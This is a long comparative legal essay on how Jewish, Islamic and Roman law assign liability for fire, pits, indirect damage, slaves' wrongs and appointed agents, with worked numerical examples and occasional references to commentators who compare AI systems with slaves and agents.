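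Suppose the cake was worth 1, the grain at that spot 10 and the rest of the stack 90. On Rabbi Yohanan's reading, in which the dog put the coal down, its owner pays 1 for the cake, 10 for the spot and 45 for the rest, or 56 in all. On Resh Lakish's reading, the owner pays 1 for the cake and 5 for the spot, or 6 in all.

The Talmud later concludes that Rabbi Yohanan accepted both theories. An arrow eventually stops, so only the property theory can explain liability for some fires. Maimonides gives such a case, in which a fire breaks out in a man's courtyard and his wall then falls down for an unrelated reason. If he had time to rebuild the wall and didn't, he pays for whatever the fire burns next door, just as he would if his ox got out.

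The arrow theory matters most when fire injures a person. Maimonides makes the person who lit the fire pay for the injury and for the victim's lost time, medical costs, pain and embarrassment, as if he had struck the victim with his own hand. The owner of an ox that injures someone pays only for the injury.

### Pits, utensils and hidden goods

Under Exodus 21:33–34, a person who digs a pit must pay if an ox or an ass falls in and dies. If the pit is in a public place, he does not own the ground, but the Talmud explains that the Torah treats the pit as his because he made the hazard.

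The rabbis read those words narrowly. "An ox" excludes a human being, so the digger owes no compensation for a person's death, though he pays for injuries. "An ass" excludes utensils, so if an ox worth 200 falls into a pit while carrying pottery worth 50, the digger pays only for the ox. A practical reason for this is hard to find, since anyone who digs a pit in a road should expect loaded animals to pass.

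The rabbis also considered pits dug or owned by more than one person. They thought a pit had to be ten handbreadths deep to kill an animal. If one man dug nine and another dug the tenth, the majority held only the second man liable, although he had done just a tenth of the digging. Judah the Patriarch agreed if the animal died, but held both men liable if it was only injured, because nine handbreadths were enough to cause an injury. If two partners owned a pit and each in turn walked past without covering it, the Mishnah made the second partner pay, since he had the last chance to prevent the accident.

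Most of the rabbis held that someone who burns a stack of grain does not pay for things hidden inside it. They inferred this from the verse on fire, which mentions stacked and standing grain, both of which are in plain view. Rabbi Judah disagreed and required payment for everything.

Maimonides narrowed the exemption for hidden goods. If someone lit the fire in the victim's own field, he pays for threshing tools and yokes, which farmers often keep in their stacks, but not for clothes or glassware. If he lit it on his own land and it spread, he does not pay for any hidden goods. The court treats the space the goods took up as if it held grain, so he pays 100 for a stack that looked like 100 worth of barley but had a cloak worth 300 inside. Someone who sets fire to a house pays for all its contents, because people normally keep their belongings at home.

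These rulings mostly depend on what the person who lit the fire could have expected to burn. But the exemption for hidden goods gives other people a way to do harm. If a man sees a fire coming and covers his neighbour's grain with straw, the grain becomes hidden and the neighbour can no longer claim compensation for it. Maimonides ruled that the man who covered it is liable only before Heaven.

### When several people feed the same fire

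*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 6 Mishnah 4* considers several people who contribute to a fire. The table shows who must pay in each case.

| What happened | Who pays in court |
|---|---|
| A man sends a fire with a competent adult | The adult who carried it |
| He sends it with a deaf-mute, a minor or a person of unsound mind | Nobody, but the sender is liable before Heaven |
| One person brings the fire and another then adds wood | The person who brought the wood |
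| One person brings the wood and another then adds fire | The person who brought the fire |
| Somebody else comes and fans the flame | The person who fanned it |
| The wind fans it | Nobody |

When one person brings wood and another brings fire, under the Mishnah the last to act pays for the damage, whichever he brought. What was there before him would have done no damage by itself, since a burning brand on bare ground goes out and a pile of logs doesn't ignite on its own. In effect this is close to the Islamic preference for holding the direct doer liable, and it has the same drawback that the earlier person pays nothing even if he guessed what would happen next.

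Wind is different because nobody is responsible for it. Maimonides limited the last row of the table to an unusual wind. If a person and the wind fan the fire together, a tradition in the Talmud makes him liable only if his breath would have been enough on its own. Maimonides simply says he is liable because he contributed to the damage.

Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish also disagreed about the incompetent carrier. An owner who hands his ox to a child pays for the damage it does, so if fire is property, a man who hands fire to a child should pay too. Resh Lakish, citing his teacher Hezekiah, answered that the Mishnah exempts the man only if he gave the child a glowing coal, which would probably have gone out if the child had not blown on it. If he gave the child an open flame, the danger was obvious and he must pay.

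Rabbi Yohanan excused the sender even when he had given the child a flame, because the child's handling of the flame starts the blaze. He held the sender liable only for also supplying chopped wood, kindling and a lamp, since that is much the same as lighting the fire himself. Maimonides followed Hezekiah on this point. The sender's liability therefore depends on how much the child had to add before what he was given became dangerous.

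When someone sends fire with a competent carrier, the sender owes nothing in court. Later authorities disagreed about whether he is liable before Heaven, as Adler explains in a note on the passage. Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish authority known as the Rema, ruled that someone who sends false witnesses to court is not liable even before Heaven, because there is no agency for wrongdoing. Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century commentator known as the Shach, held that the sender is always liable before Heaven. In his view, the Mishnah doesn't mention this liability in the case of fire because the carrier has to pay, leaving the sender nothing to pay. If so, the sender would presumably have a moral debt when the carrier is bankrupt.

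### Grama and garmi

Jewish law calls indirect damage *grama* if it is too remote for a court to order payment, and *garmi* if it is close enough that the court can. Examples of grama in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gerama and Garme* include putting a ladder against a pigeon loft, which lets a weasel climb up and eat the birds, leaving poison where someone's animal will eat it, and setting another person's dog on a victim. Its examples of garmi include burning a creditor's bond, wrongly valuing coins that someone then buys at a loss, and telling bandits where to find a person's property.

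According to one opinion in the Talmud, a man who burns a bond for a debt of 100 has destroyed only a piece of paper. Maimonides ruled that he must pay the full 100, because the creditor can no longer prove the debt.

Grama is still forbidden, even though a person who causes damage this way doesn't have to pay for what has already happened. Isserles ruled that the community should ban him until he stops, and Jehiel Michael Epstein, a nineteenth-century authority in Lithuania, wrote that the court should force him to remove the cause.

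Din Online (2018) traces the exemption to a comparison with the Sabbath. Winnowing grain on the Sabbath is forbidden even though the wind does much of the work, because that is how people normally winnow. Rav Ashi, a leading Babylonian rabbi of around 400, explained that in damages, by contrast, a person who needs an unusually strong wind to do the damage has only caused it indirectly.

The medieval commentators had great difficulty saying what separates garmi from grama. Their main tests are as follows:

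- **No difference.** Rashi thought the two words meant the same thing, and that the rabbis who excused one also excused the other. Since the accepted law makes people pay for garmi, it is hard to see what would be left of the exemption.
- **Immediacy.** Most of the Tosafists, the authors of the Tosafot, counted damage as garmi if it follows immediately from what the person did. This fits the burned bond well. It fits the informer less well, since the victim loses nothing until the bandits arrive.
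- **Frequency.** Isaac ben Abraham, a French Tosafist known as the Ritzba, thought there was no difference in principle. The rabbis made people pay for the common kinds of indirect damage, as a fine.
- **Foreseeability.** The modern legal historian Shalom Albeck proposed that grama is damage nobody could have foreseen, while garmi is foreseeable damage that also required carelessness by someone else. A client who loses money on one expert's advice, when he could have asked others, was careless too, so his case is garmi. If there was only one expert to ask, everyone agrees that the expert must pay. This explains bad advice better than it explains the bond, since the creditor was not careless.

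The informer's liability is surprising because the bandits are competent adults who chose to steal, and a rule that always held the direct doer liable first would excuse the informer. Later Hanafi jurists similarly made a person who maliciously denounced someone to the authorities pay for what the authorities took, which they justified as a deterrent. In both traditions, a causer can be made to pay when the direct doer is out of reach and the causer knew exactly what the doer would do.

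Outside such cases, the two traditions treat people who cause harm indirectly very differently. A man who leaves poison for his neighbour's goat has transgressed, so under Article 924 he would presumably have to pay for the goat. In Jewish law, on the reading that counts this as grama, a court would not make him pay, even if he wanted the goat to die.

### Indirectness as a way to escape payment

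The Ritzba argued that without the fine, people would deliberately damage each other's property by indirect means and rely on the exemption. This reasoning applies well beyond his period.

Asher Weiss, a contemporary Israeli authority, took up this argument when asked about a man who writes cheques that bounce. Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* reports that Weiss found eight explanations of garmi in the commentaries and relied on the Ritzba's, which Isserles had also followed. Weiss wrote that most damage in a modern economy is indirect, so Jewish law could not govern an economy if it never enforced payment for such damage.

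Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015), who headed Yeshivat Har Etzion, went further in his lectures on garmi. He argued that on the Ritzba's view, the rabbis imposed liability where they saw a social need for it, not according to a hidden principle. Since commerce and technology keep increasing that need, he called on today's authorities to pass a formal enactment (*takkanah*) that would reclassify many kinds of indirect damage as garmi. He thought this would also improve the Torah's reputation.

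Judge Moshe Drori of the Jerusalem District Court relied on Lichtenstein in a case about a flawed Israel Postal Authority tender for mailboxes. A company that lost the tender sued for the profits it would have made. Drori accepted that Jewish law treats lost profits as grama, for which the victim has only a grievance. But he held the authority liable, reasoning that damage by public bodies should count as common, so that no branch of government could ignore the rules on fair tenders and cause a bidder to lose the contract.

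Drori's ruling shows how far judges can stretch the frequency test. He declared as a matter of policy that the law should treat unfair tenders as common, without finding that they were. A formal enactment would at least make it clear that somebody was changing the law, which may be why Lichtenstein asked for one. Treating the liability as a fine is also awkward, because nobody has to pay a fine on his own confession, so a man who admitted burning a bond might owe less than one who denied it.

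The *Jewish Vues* column applies the frequency test to AI. It classifies harm done by an AI system as grama, because such systems behave unpredictably, but argues that the harm is becoming common enough to count as garmi. It concludes that owners should pay when the damage is typical and foreseeable. Under that test, the first people to suffer a new kind of damage would get nothing, because it would not yet be common.

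## Slaves: harm done by someone who can understand and choose

Holding the person who did the harm liable helps the victim only if that person can pay. If a slave knowingly burned a neighbour's grain, he had nothing to pay with, because under rabbinic law anything he earned belonged to his owner. The victim had to bear the loss unless the law charged the owner, who had not set the fire, or let the victim take the slave. The rabbis mostly left the loss with the victim. Muslim and Roman jurists let the owner choose between paying and handing over the slave.

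### The Sadducees' argument

The debate between the Pharisees and the Sadducees is in Mishnah Yadayim 4:7. Brand, in *Disputes Between Pharisees and Sadducees*, thinks exchanges of this kind probably date from the first century BCE or the first century CE. The Sadducees' argument has four steps:

1. An owner pays when his ox or donkey does damage. The Pharisees agreed with this.
2. He has no duty to make his ox or donkey keep the commandments.
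3. He does have a duty to make his slave keep them. (Rabbinic law bound a non-Jewish slave in a Jewish household to many of the commandments.)
4. He is therefore more responsible for his slave than for his ox, and should all the more pay for the damage his slave does.

Brand points out that this is a fairly complicated argument from a lesser case to a greater one, because it moves from religious duty to damage. That is also its weakness, since a duty to make a slave rest on the Sabbath doesn't obviously include a duty to pay for grain he burns. The argument is more convincing if it is based on control, because a master with enough authority to make his slave keep the Sabbath should be able to keep him out of a neighbour's field.

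The Pharisees did not dispute that step, but answered that a slave, unlike an ox or a donkey, has understanding. If owners were liable, they added, a slave angered by his owner could burn somebody else's grain stack and make the owner pay for it.

The rabbis wrote both sides of the debate and, as the Posen Library notes, always gave the Pharisees the last word. The Sadducees could have replied that in this example the owner provokes the slave, and that making him pay would give him a reason not to. Torah in Motion points out the same detail in the Talmud's version, where the slave acts because his master has insulted him. Under the Pharisees' rule, a neighbour who insulted nobody bears the loss of his grain.

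### Responsibility and spite

The Pharisees' answer contains two reasons for exempting the owner. The first is that the slave understands what he is doing, so he is responsible for the fire, as a free man would be. The second is that a slave who knew his owner would have to pay could set fires out of spite to ruin him. Both reasons depend on the slave's understanding, but in some cases only one of them excuses the owner.

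The Talmud discusses the exemption when it explains why the Torah needed to mention goring at all. The owner of an animal that eats a crop has to pay, even though the animal does not mean to do harm. An ox that gores does mean harm, so it might seem obvious that its owner has to pay too. The first answer in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 4* is that someone could have compared the ox to a slave, who also means to do harm but whose owner is exempt, and concluded that the ox's owner is exempt too.

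Rav Ashi rejected the comparison because a slave's owner is exempt for a special reason. A slave whose master provoked him might burn someone's grain and so cost his master a hundred *maneh* (ten thousand dinars) every day. Rav Ashi mentions only this risk of spite. If it is the whole reason for the exemption, then without it an owner would have to pay for his slave's damage, as he does for his ox's.

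Ten thousand dinars is also the Mishnah's price for a very expensive slave, so on Rav Ashi's figures a single fire could cost the owner as much as the slave was worth, or far more. The rabbis already capped the owner's liability for a harmless ox at the ox's value. With a similar cap for slaves, an angry slave could have cost his owner no more than his own price, which he could do anyway by running away. The Talmud doesn't consider such a cap.

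Maimonides combines the two reasons in *The Laws Pertaining to Theft*. Although slaves are property, their owners are not liable for the damage they do, because slaves have understanding and their owners cannot guard them. In his version of the example, the angry slave burns a stack worth a thousand dinars. Ariel Shlomo Morris (2021), in *Eved ve-Amah* ("Slave and Maidservant"), notes that liability then depends on the ability to guard as well as on ownership. Slaves are therefore a difficult case for the theory that ownership alone makes someone liable.

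Later authorities tested the reasons on cases where spite was unlikely or impossible:

- **Accidents.** A slave who drops a jar is not plotting against anyone. Jonah Gerondi, a thirteenth-century Catalan rabbi, thought it obvious that the owner is exempt here, because people can normally be trusted to look after themselves. In his view, only deliberate harm needed a special exemption.
- **Killing.** Suppose a slave kills someone after witnesses have warned him that a court will execute him. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Prague, argued that nobody would die merely to cost his master money, so the owner must pay.
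- **Offences punished by flogging.** Chaim Ozer Grodzinski, a rabbi in Vilna who died in 1940, extended Landau's argument to a slave who would be flogged. Morris objects that Maimonides has slaves punished for all the damage they do and still exempts their owners.
- **A slave of unsound mind.** One commentator inferred from Maimonides' words about understanding that the owner pays for such a slave. The Meiri thought the exemption covered him too.

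If the owner is exempt because the slave is responsible for his own choices, the owner should also be exempt in the killing case. Landau's ruling makes sense only if the exemption is based on spite. The twelfth-century German rabbi Eliezer ben Nathan also relied on spite, and he held an owner liable for ordering a slave to steal or to injure someone. That case belongs with the law of appointed agents.

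### The slave's own debt

The Mishnah's other rule on slaves holds them more responsible. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 8 Mishnah 4*, anyone who injures a slave or a married woman must pay, but a slave or a married woman who injures someone else is exempt, though they must pay later if the slave is freed or the woman is divorced. Bartenura explained that they are liable from the start but have nothing to pay with.

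The same passage exempts minors, deaf-mutes and people of unsound mind, but for them the exemption is permanent. In *One Who Injures a Person or Property*, Maimonides ruled that they owe nothing even if the child grows up or the person recovers, because they lacked understanding at the time. A slave had understanding, so Maimonides compared him to a debtor with no assets, who has to pay if he becomes rich. (The English edition calls him a "creditor", but the Hebrew term can mean either, and only "debtor" makes sense here.)

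Suppose a slave worth 500 burns a stack worth 800. The victim gets nothing that day from the slave or his owner. If the owner later frees the slave and the slave earns some money, the slave owes the full 800. But the owner has no duty to the victim, and if he never frees the slave, the victim never gets paid.

An owner pays nothing when his non-Jewish slave injures somebody, but he collects the compensation when somebody else injures the slave. He receives all five payments that the law imposes for an injury, including the payment for the slave's pain.

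Maimonides wrote that courts should severely beat slaves who steal or do damage, so that they don't make a habit of it. He gave the same advice about children who steal, though with blows suited to their strength. Beating may have discouraged slaves from burning grain, but it did not compensate a neighbour whose grain had already burned, and it gave owners no reason to supervise their slaves.

### Did the Torah exempt the owner, or did the rabbis?

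Later authorities disagreed about whether an owner's exemption comes from the Torah or from the rabbis. Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* summarises the dispute. Meir Auerbach, a nineteenth-century Polish rabbi, held that under the Torah a person must pay for his slave's damage and that the rabbis exempted him to prevent mischief. Epstein ruled the same way in his *Arukh HaShulchan*. The Hazon Ish held that the Torah never made owners liable for damage done by their slaves.

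Jewish Vues' *Slave Being A Mazik* ("mazik" means one who does damage) explains the Hazon Ish's main argument, which concerns the word "ox". The law of goring in Exodus mentions only oxen, and the rabbis extended it to other animals by comparing it with the commandment to let animals rest on the Sabbath. They used the same comparison to extend the ban on ploughing with two kinds of animal together, but not to human beings. If a person does not count as an "ox" for ploughing, a slave should not count as one for damage. On this view, the exemption comes from the Torah's silence about slaves, and the Talmud's story about the angry slave only explains it. Morris reports that the Hazon Ish considered the story an exaggeration.

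He also argued from a Talmudic passage that discusses whether the owner of a goring ox might be exempt under the Torah because the owner of a slave is exempt. The comparison would be odd if the rabbis had invented the slave exemption, since a rabbinic rule cannot show what the Torah requires.

The other side can answer that Rav Ashi rejected the comparison. Morris finds a reading in a medieval gloss from the school of Sens in which the Talmud first assumed that the exemption came from the Torah, then concluded that it was rabbinic. This reading fits Rav Ashi's words well, since his worry about what slaves might do "each day" sounds like a reason for a protective enactment and would be strange if owners had never been liable.

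Both sides can explain the story of King Yannai, who ruled Judea in the first century BCE and whose slave killed a man. Simeon ben Shetach, who led the court, made the king attend the trial because the owner of an ox must be present when a court judges his ox. On Landau's view, the king had to come because he might have to pay. The Hazon Ish would have to say that the king came because he stood to lose a slave, and a court may not take a man's property without hearing him.

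The dispute matters in practice when spite is impossible. If the rabbis made the exemption to protect owners from spite, it can reasonably be limited to slaves who might act from spite, but if the Torah never imposed liability, the owner is exempt whatever the slave's motive. The answer therefore also matters to people who compare AI agents with slaves.

### Surrender or ransom in Islamic law

In Islamic law, a slave's offence attaches to his *raqaba*, literally his neck, meaning his person. The owner can then choose between ransom and surrender. Malik set out the rule in the book *Wills and Testaments* of his *Muwatta*, which records the law as scholars in Medina practised it in the eighth century. The owner may keep the slave by paying the value of what the slave took or spoiled, or compensation for a wound the slave inflicted. Or he may surrender the slave and owe nothing more.

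According to Altun, a slave who killed someone was handed over to the victim's family, or the owner sold him to pay the blood money. The sixteenth-century jurist Ibn Hajar al-Haytami reported that all scholars agreed on this. For damage to property, compensation came first from the slave's own assets, if he had any. A slave who killed deliberately could also be executed, as a free killer could. The choice between surrender and ransom therefore mattered most for accidental killings and for families who preferred money.

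Suppose again that the slave is worth 500, and that he injures someone whose compensation comes to 800. If the owner surrenders him, the owner loses 500 and the victim is 300 short. The schools disagreed about what the owner must pay to keep him:

| Opinion | Cost of keeping the slave | What the victim gets if he is surrendered or sold |
|---|---|---|
| Malikis and Hanafis | 800 | 500 |
| Al-Shafi'i's later opinion, and one report from Ibn Hanbal | 500 | 500 |
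| Al-Shafi'i's earlier opinion, and another report from Ibn Hanbal | 800 | 500 |

In the standard English version of Malik's rule, the claim "does not exceed the price of the slave", which sounds like a cap of 500 on everything the owner might pay. But the Arabic, printed in *Hadith 1476Q1*, limits the claim to the slave's person. An owner who wants to keep the slave must still pay the whole compensation.

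Malik's ruling on a slave whom the owner could not surrender confirms this reading. An owner could not sell or give away an *umm walad*, an enslaved woman who had borne his child. In *The Mudabbar*, another book of the *Muwatta*, her owner pays for an injury she causes, but never more than her value. Malik explained that paying her value takes the place of surrendering her. So if she is worth 500 and the compensation for the injury is 800, the owner pays 500 and keeps her, whereas he would have to pay 800 to keep an ordinary slave.

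The argument for capping the ransom at 500 is that the victim's claim is against the slave, so a victim who receives the slave's full price has received all he was entitled to. Ibn Qudama recorded the counterargument that somebody might have bid more than the estimated value if the owner had put the slave up for sale. The disagreement affects only owners who would pay more than the slave's price to keep him. If a skilled slave would sell for 500 but is worth 900 to his owner, the Malikis and Hanafis in effect make the owner pay 800, and the victim recovers everything. Under al-Shafi'i's later opinion, the owner pays only 500, which leaves the victim 300 short.

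Al-Marghinani explained why Hanafi law involves the owner. When a free person injures someone by accident, his kin group pays, so that one mistake does not ruin him. A slave has no such group, so his owner takes its place because the slave looks to him for protection. But the owner is only one person, and paying could ruin him, so the law lets him surrender the slave instead.

Al-Nawawi wrote that if the slave dies or runs away before the owner has paid, the owner owes nothing, unless he had refused a demand to hand the slave over. He also considered a slave who injures a second person. If each injury comes to 400, an owner who ransoms the slave after each injury pays 800 in total. If he has not yet paid for the first when the second happens, he can ransom the slave from both claims for 500, which the two victims share, so he can pay less by delaying.

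The Hanafis were stricter with owners who tried to avoid liability. An owner who frees or sells the slave knowing of the injury is treated as having chosen to pay the ransom, so he owes the full 800. If he frees the slave without knowing, he owes the smaller of the slave's value and the compensation, here 500. Jewish law made it easier to avoid responsibility for an ox, since selling it cancelled its record.

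An owner might also have promised that the slave would go free when the owner died. According to *Muwatta Malik*, the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz, who ruled from 717 to 720, ordered the owner of such a slave to surrender the slave's labour, which was all he still owned of him. The slave served the injured person until he had worked off the compensation, then returned to his owner if the owner was still alive. The victim could in time recover the full 800 this way, even if the owner would not have paid that much to keep the slave.

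Surrender was hardest on the slave, who could lose his home and family over an accident and become the property of someone with a reason to hate him. The jurists mostly discussed the choice as a matter between the owner and the victim.

### The slave authorised to trade

Owners often let slaves run shops or trade for them. In Islamic law, a slave with this permission was a *ma'dhun*, an authorised slave, and could make binding contracts and run up debts. The Hanafis held that an owner who watched his slave buying and selling and said nothing had authorised him, and that permission for one kind of trade covered every kind. The owner could withdraw permission only by making this known in the market where the slave traded, so that merchants would not go on lending to the slave.

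If the business failed, the schools disagreed about what the creditors could take. All of them let the creditors take the goods and earnings the slave held. The Hanafis also let them have the slave himself sold, unless the owner paid the debts. The creditors shared the price in proportion to what each was owed, and the slave owed any remainder after he was freed. Al-Shafi'i did not allow the sale, because he thought an owner who lets his slave trade hopes to gain something new and does not mean to risk the slave he already has. The Malikis also protected the slave from sale.

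The tenth-century Hanbali jurist al-Khiraqi went furthest in the creditors' favour. If a slave borrowed without permission to trade, the owner could either surrender him or pay the debt up to the slave's value. If the owner had given permission, and so told the market that his slave could do business, he had to pay everything the slave had borrowed, as if he had borrowed it himself.

Merchants could protect themselves better than accident victims could. A merchant chose to deal with the slave, and could ask about his stock and his permission, charge more for the risk or refuse to lend, while the owner of a grain stack had no chance to refuse. It is therefore odd that some jurists gave creditors more than they gave victims. Al-Khiraqi would make the slave's owner pay a trading slave's debt of 800 in full but let him surrender a slave worth 500 for an injury of 800. The best explanation is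 that the owner agreed to the borrowing, at least in general, but never to the injury.

### Roman surrender and the peculium

Under Roman law, too, when a slave committed a delict (a civil wrong such as theft or damage), the victim could bring a *noxal action* against the owner, who then either paid the ordinary damages or gave the slave to the victim. W. W. Buckland describes this rule in the chapter *The Slave as Man* of his 1908 book, the standard English work on Roman slavery. According to Buckland, the system began as private vengeance, and owners at first bought off the victim's revenge by agreement. Later the victim could demand payment, and the owner could surrender the slave instead.

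The Emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook, gives a different reason, that it would be unfair for a slave's wickedness to make his owner lose more than the slave himself. This is close to the Islamic reasoning, and it would have addressed Rav Ashi's worry about unlimited claims.

In Roman law, liability followed the slave, so the victim sued the buyer if the owner had sold him, or the former slave himself if the owner had freed him. An owner who knew what his slave was about to do and could have stopped him lost the right to surrender him and had to pay in full. Under the *Institutes*, a surrendered slave could claim his freedom once he had earned enough to make good the damage, even if his new owner objected. This made surrender more like forced labour to pay off a debt than a permanent transfer.

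*Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) traces how Roman law developed separate rules for slaves' contracts. Under the oldest law, an owner profited from his slave's contracts, but neither he nor the slave could be sued on them. As slaves came to run more businesses after the second century BCE, merchants grew reluctant to deal with them. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, therefore added a series of remedies against owners.

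Three of these remedies put no limit on what the owner might owe. One applied when the owner had put the slave in charge of a ship, another when he had appointed him to manage a business, and the third when he had ordered or later approved a particular transaction. The owner was liable only for dealings within the scope of the appointment, so an owner who had told his slave to sell oil was not liable if the slave used his position to buy horses.

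Other remedies limited the owner's liability. The best known depended on the *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the owner but that he allowed the slave to manage as his own. A merchant could sue the owner up to the amount in the fund. But the owner could first deduct whatever the slave owed him, so even a large fund might leave nothing for other creditors. If the owner knew that the slave was trading with goods from the fund, another remedy made him share those goods with the merchants in proportion to their claims. If the slave's contract had enriched the owner, as when the slave bought timber and used it to repair the owner's house, the owner owed the value of that benefit even if the fund was empty.

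Suppose a slave worth 500 holds goods worth 300. He owes merchants 1,200, and he owes his owner 300 for stock the owner supplied.

| Rule | What the merchants recover | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Roman, peculium only | 0 | The owner's 300 uses up the fund |
| Roman, owner knew of the trading | 240 | Their share of the goods |
| Roman, owner appointed him manager | 1,200 | The owner's own property |
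| Al-Shafi'i | 300 | The goods |
| Hanafi | 800 | The goods and the price of the slave |
| Al-Khiraqi | 1,200 | The owner's own property |

In the second row, the claims total 1,500, so the merchants get four-fifths of the goods. The Hanafis did not need a rule about deductions, because they held that an owner cannot be his own slave's creditor. Merchants under Hanafi law therefore did better than Roman merchants who could rely only on the peculium, but this left the slave worse off.

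Heine and Quintavalla think modern writers focus too much on the peculium, the one part of the system that looks like a limited company. They see the Romans' real achievement as having several remedies that matched the owner's liability to what he had authorised. This is persuasive for contracts, but it leaves out the victims of theft, fire and injury, who depended on noxal surrender.

### What the rules did to owners and victims

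The earlier example of the slave worth 500 and the loss of 800 gives the clearest comparison of the rules on harm, if we assume the owner neither ordered the harm nor knew of it.

| Rule | What the owner stands to lose | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| The Sadducees, if they meant full payment | 800 | 800 |
| The rabbis | 0 | Nothing, unless the slave is freed and can pay |
| Islamic and Roman surrender | 500 | 500, or more if the owner prefers to pay |

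The Sadducees' rule does most for the victim and gives the owner the strongest reason to supervise his slaves and treat them well. It is also most open to the Pharisees' objection that a slave with a grudge could ruin his owner by causing damage. The seriousness of that danger depends on how many slaves would have risked a severe beating for revenge. Neither the Mishnah nor Rav Ashi cites a case in which it happened.

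The rabbinic rule removes that danger completely, but it also removes the owner's financial reason to care what his slaves do to other people. An owner could save money by starving his slaves and letting them steal from the neighbours, who would have no claim on him. Religious duty, public opinion and the prospect of a court beating a slave he needed for work may have restrained him.

Under surrender, the owner can lose the slave's price but no more. He has little reason to worry about a sick or elderly slave who would sell for 50, even if that slave looks after a furnace that could burn down the street. The slave's market price also limits what the victim can recover, however badly he was hurt.

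Surrender limits how much the rabbis' spiteful slave can cost his owner, but it could also give a slave a reason to do damage. If he hated his owner and liked the neighbour, he could damage the neighbour's property and hope to be handed over. A Roman or Muslim owner could prevent this by paying the damages and keeping him, though for a loss of 800 the Malikis and Hanafis would have made the Muslim owner pay more than the slave's market price.

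## Appointed agents: orders, wrongdoing and departures from instructions

Oxen and slaves usually do harm that their owners never asked for, whereas an appointed agent does what somebody sent him to do. Jewish and Muslim jurists still charged most of the resulting harm to the agent rather than the sender, since the agent understood the order and could have refused it.

### What agency means

In Jewish law, a man can betroth a woman, divorce his wife or set aside a priest's share of his crop by sending somebody else to do it, because a person's agent is treated as the person himself. *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence*, in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics, reproduces a Talmudic passage in which Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha derives this rule from Exodus 12:6, where "the whole assembly" slaughters the Passover lamb. Only one member of each group does the slaughtering,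 so his act must count as everybody's.

If Shimon gives a woman a ring as Reuven's agent, she is betrothed to Reuven, as though Reuven had handed it to her himself. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Appointing a Shaliach to Perform an Aveira* points out that agency is needed only where the law requires a person's own act. If a man ignores his pet lion and it gets out and mauls someone, he pays because his negligence caused the injury, so there is no need to treat the lion as his agent.

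An agent can't fulfil duties that a person must perform with his own body. Isaiah di Trani, a thirteenth-century Italian commentator, gave this as the reason a man can't send someone to sit in a festival hut for him. Aryeh Leib Heller, who wrote in Galicia around 1800, thought the agent's act still counts as the sender's, though the agent's body doesn't. If I send you to put on my tefillin (the leather boxes worn in prayer), the law treats me as having put them on your head rather than my own.

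A Jew's agent must be a Jewish adult of sound mind. The law in question must also apply to him, so a slave, who isn't subject to the laws of marriage and divorce, can't receive a bill of divorce for a woman. The rabbis derived the exclusion of minors from the word "man" in the relevant verses. An agent also needs understanding because he often has to work out what his sender wants. A small child can carry a basket to a priest, but he can't judge how generous the farmer would wish to be.

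The sender needs understanding too. Suppose a husband appoints an agent to deliver a bill of divorce and then becomes insane before the agent arrives. Maimonides held that the divorce is valid under the Torah, and that the rabbis invalidated it only so that people would not think an insane man can divorce his wife. According to the *Tur*, it is invalid under the Torah itself.

### Why the sender of a wrongdoer goes free

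When someone sends a competent adult with a fire and it does damage, the adult pays and the sender does not. In Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, the rabbis ask why the sender is exempt if an agent's act counts as the sender's own. They answer that there is no agency for wrongdoing, because a person should obey the master when the master's words conflict with the student's. Here the master is God and the student is the sender, so the agent should have refused.

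This explains why the agent is guilty, but not why the sender should go free, since the law could have blamed them both. The Tosafists answered that a sender doesn't expect his agent to break God's law for him, so he can't have meant the appointment seriously. Joshua Falk, a Polish commentator who died in 1614, wrote that the sender can plead that he thought the agent would ignore him (translated in Sefaria's *SBHC Summer Kollel*).

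That plea is hard to believe from a man who has paid a killer in advance. Simeon ben Tzemach Duran, a rabbi in Algiers (1361–1444), therefore held that if the agent was a known wrongdoer, the sender had every reason to expect obedience, and the agency is valid. Isserles adopted this view. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira*, Shabbetai ha-Kohen rejected it because he thought the rule rests on verses of the Torah, which make no exception for known wrongdoers.

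The main verse is Leviticus 17:4, which puts the guilt for slaughtering an offering outside the Temple on "that man". The rabbis took this to mean him and not his agent, and they applied the rule to the whole Torah.

Whether the rule rests on reasoning or on a verse also matters when a man sends an agent to betroth a woman he is forbidden to marry. If it rests on the reasoning that the appointment was never serious, there was no agency and she is not betrothed. If it rests on a verse that only keeps the guilt from passing to the sender, she may be betrothed to him while the agent bears the sin.

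### The exceptions

The rabbis found three wrongs for which the sender is responsible. One is the misuse of property consecrated to the Temple. If the agent followed his instructions, the householder who sent him must bring the guilt offering. If the agent departed from them, the agent must bring it. In the Mishnah's example of a departure, the householder tells the agent to serve the guests meat, and the agent serves them liver.

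The second exception concerns a thief who has someone else slaughter or sell the animal he stole. Under Exodus 21:37, a thief who slaughters or sells a stolen ox pays five times its value, or four times for a sheep. If the ox was worth 200, he owes 1,000 even though another man killed it. The rabbis reasoned that a sale always needs a second person, and because the verse mentions slaughter alongside sale, the thief is also liable when a second person does the slaughtering.

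The third is a keeper who tells his slave or agent to use goods left in his care. The school of Hillel held the keeper liable, citing the words "for every matter of trespass". The school of Shammai used the same words to make a keeper liable for merely intending to misuse the goods.

The rabbis argued that these cases were exceptions and that there is generally no agency for wrongdoing. If the Torah had meant to state a general principle, one case would have been enough, so giving two showed that each is special. Those who didn't accept this way of reading had to rely on the verse about "that man" for the same rule.

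The first exception has a simpler explanation. Leviticus describes the misuse of consecrated property as a sin committed "through error", so an agent who doesn't know that a coin belongs to the Temple sees no conflict between God's words and the sender's. This doesn't explain the case of the thief's butcher, who may know that the ox is stolen.

Yeshivat Har Etzion sets out two theories of the exceptions. Either agency really works in these cases, or the sender pays simply because he caused the wrong, for which he needs no agent. Several cases test the theories:

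- A man sends a child to take something consecrated. The Mishnah makes the man liable, although a child can't be an agent. This supports the idea that he pays as the cause. Jacob Lorberbaum, an authority of the early nineteenth century, said the same of a gentile messenger.
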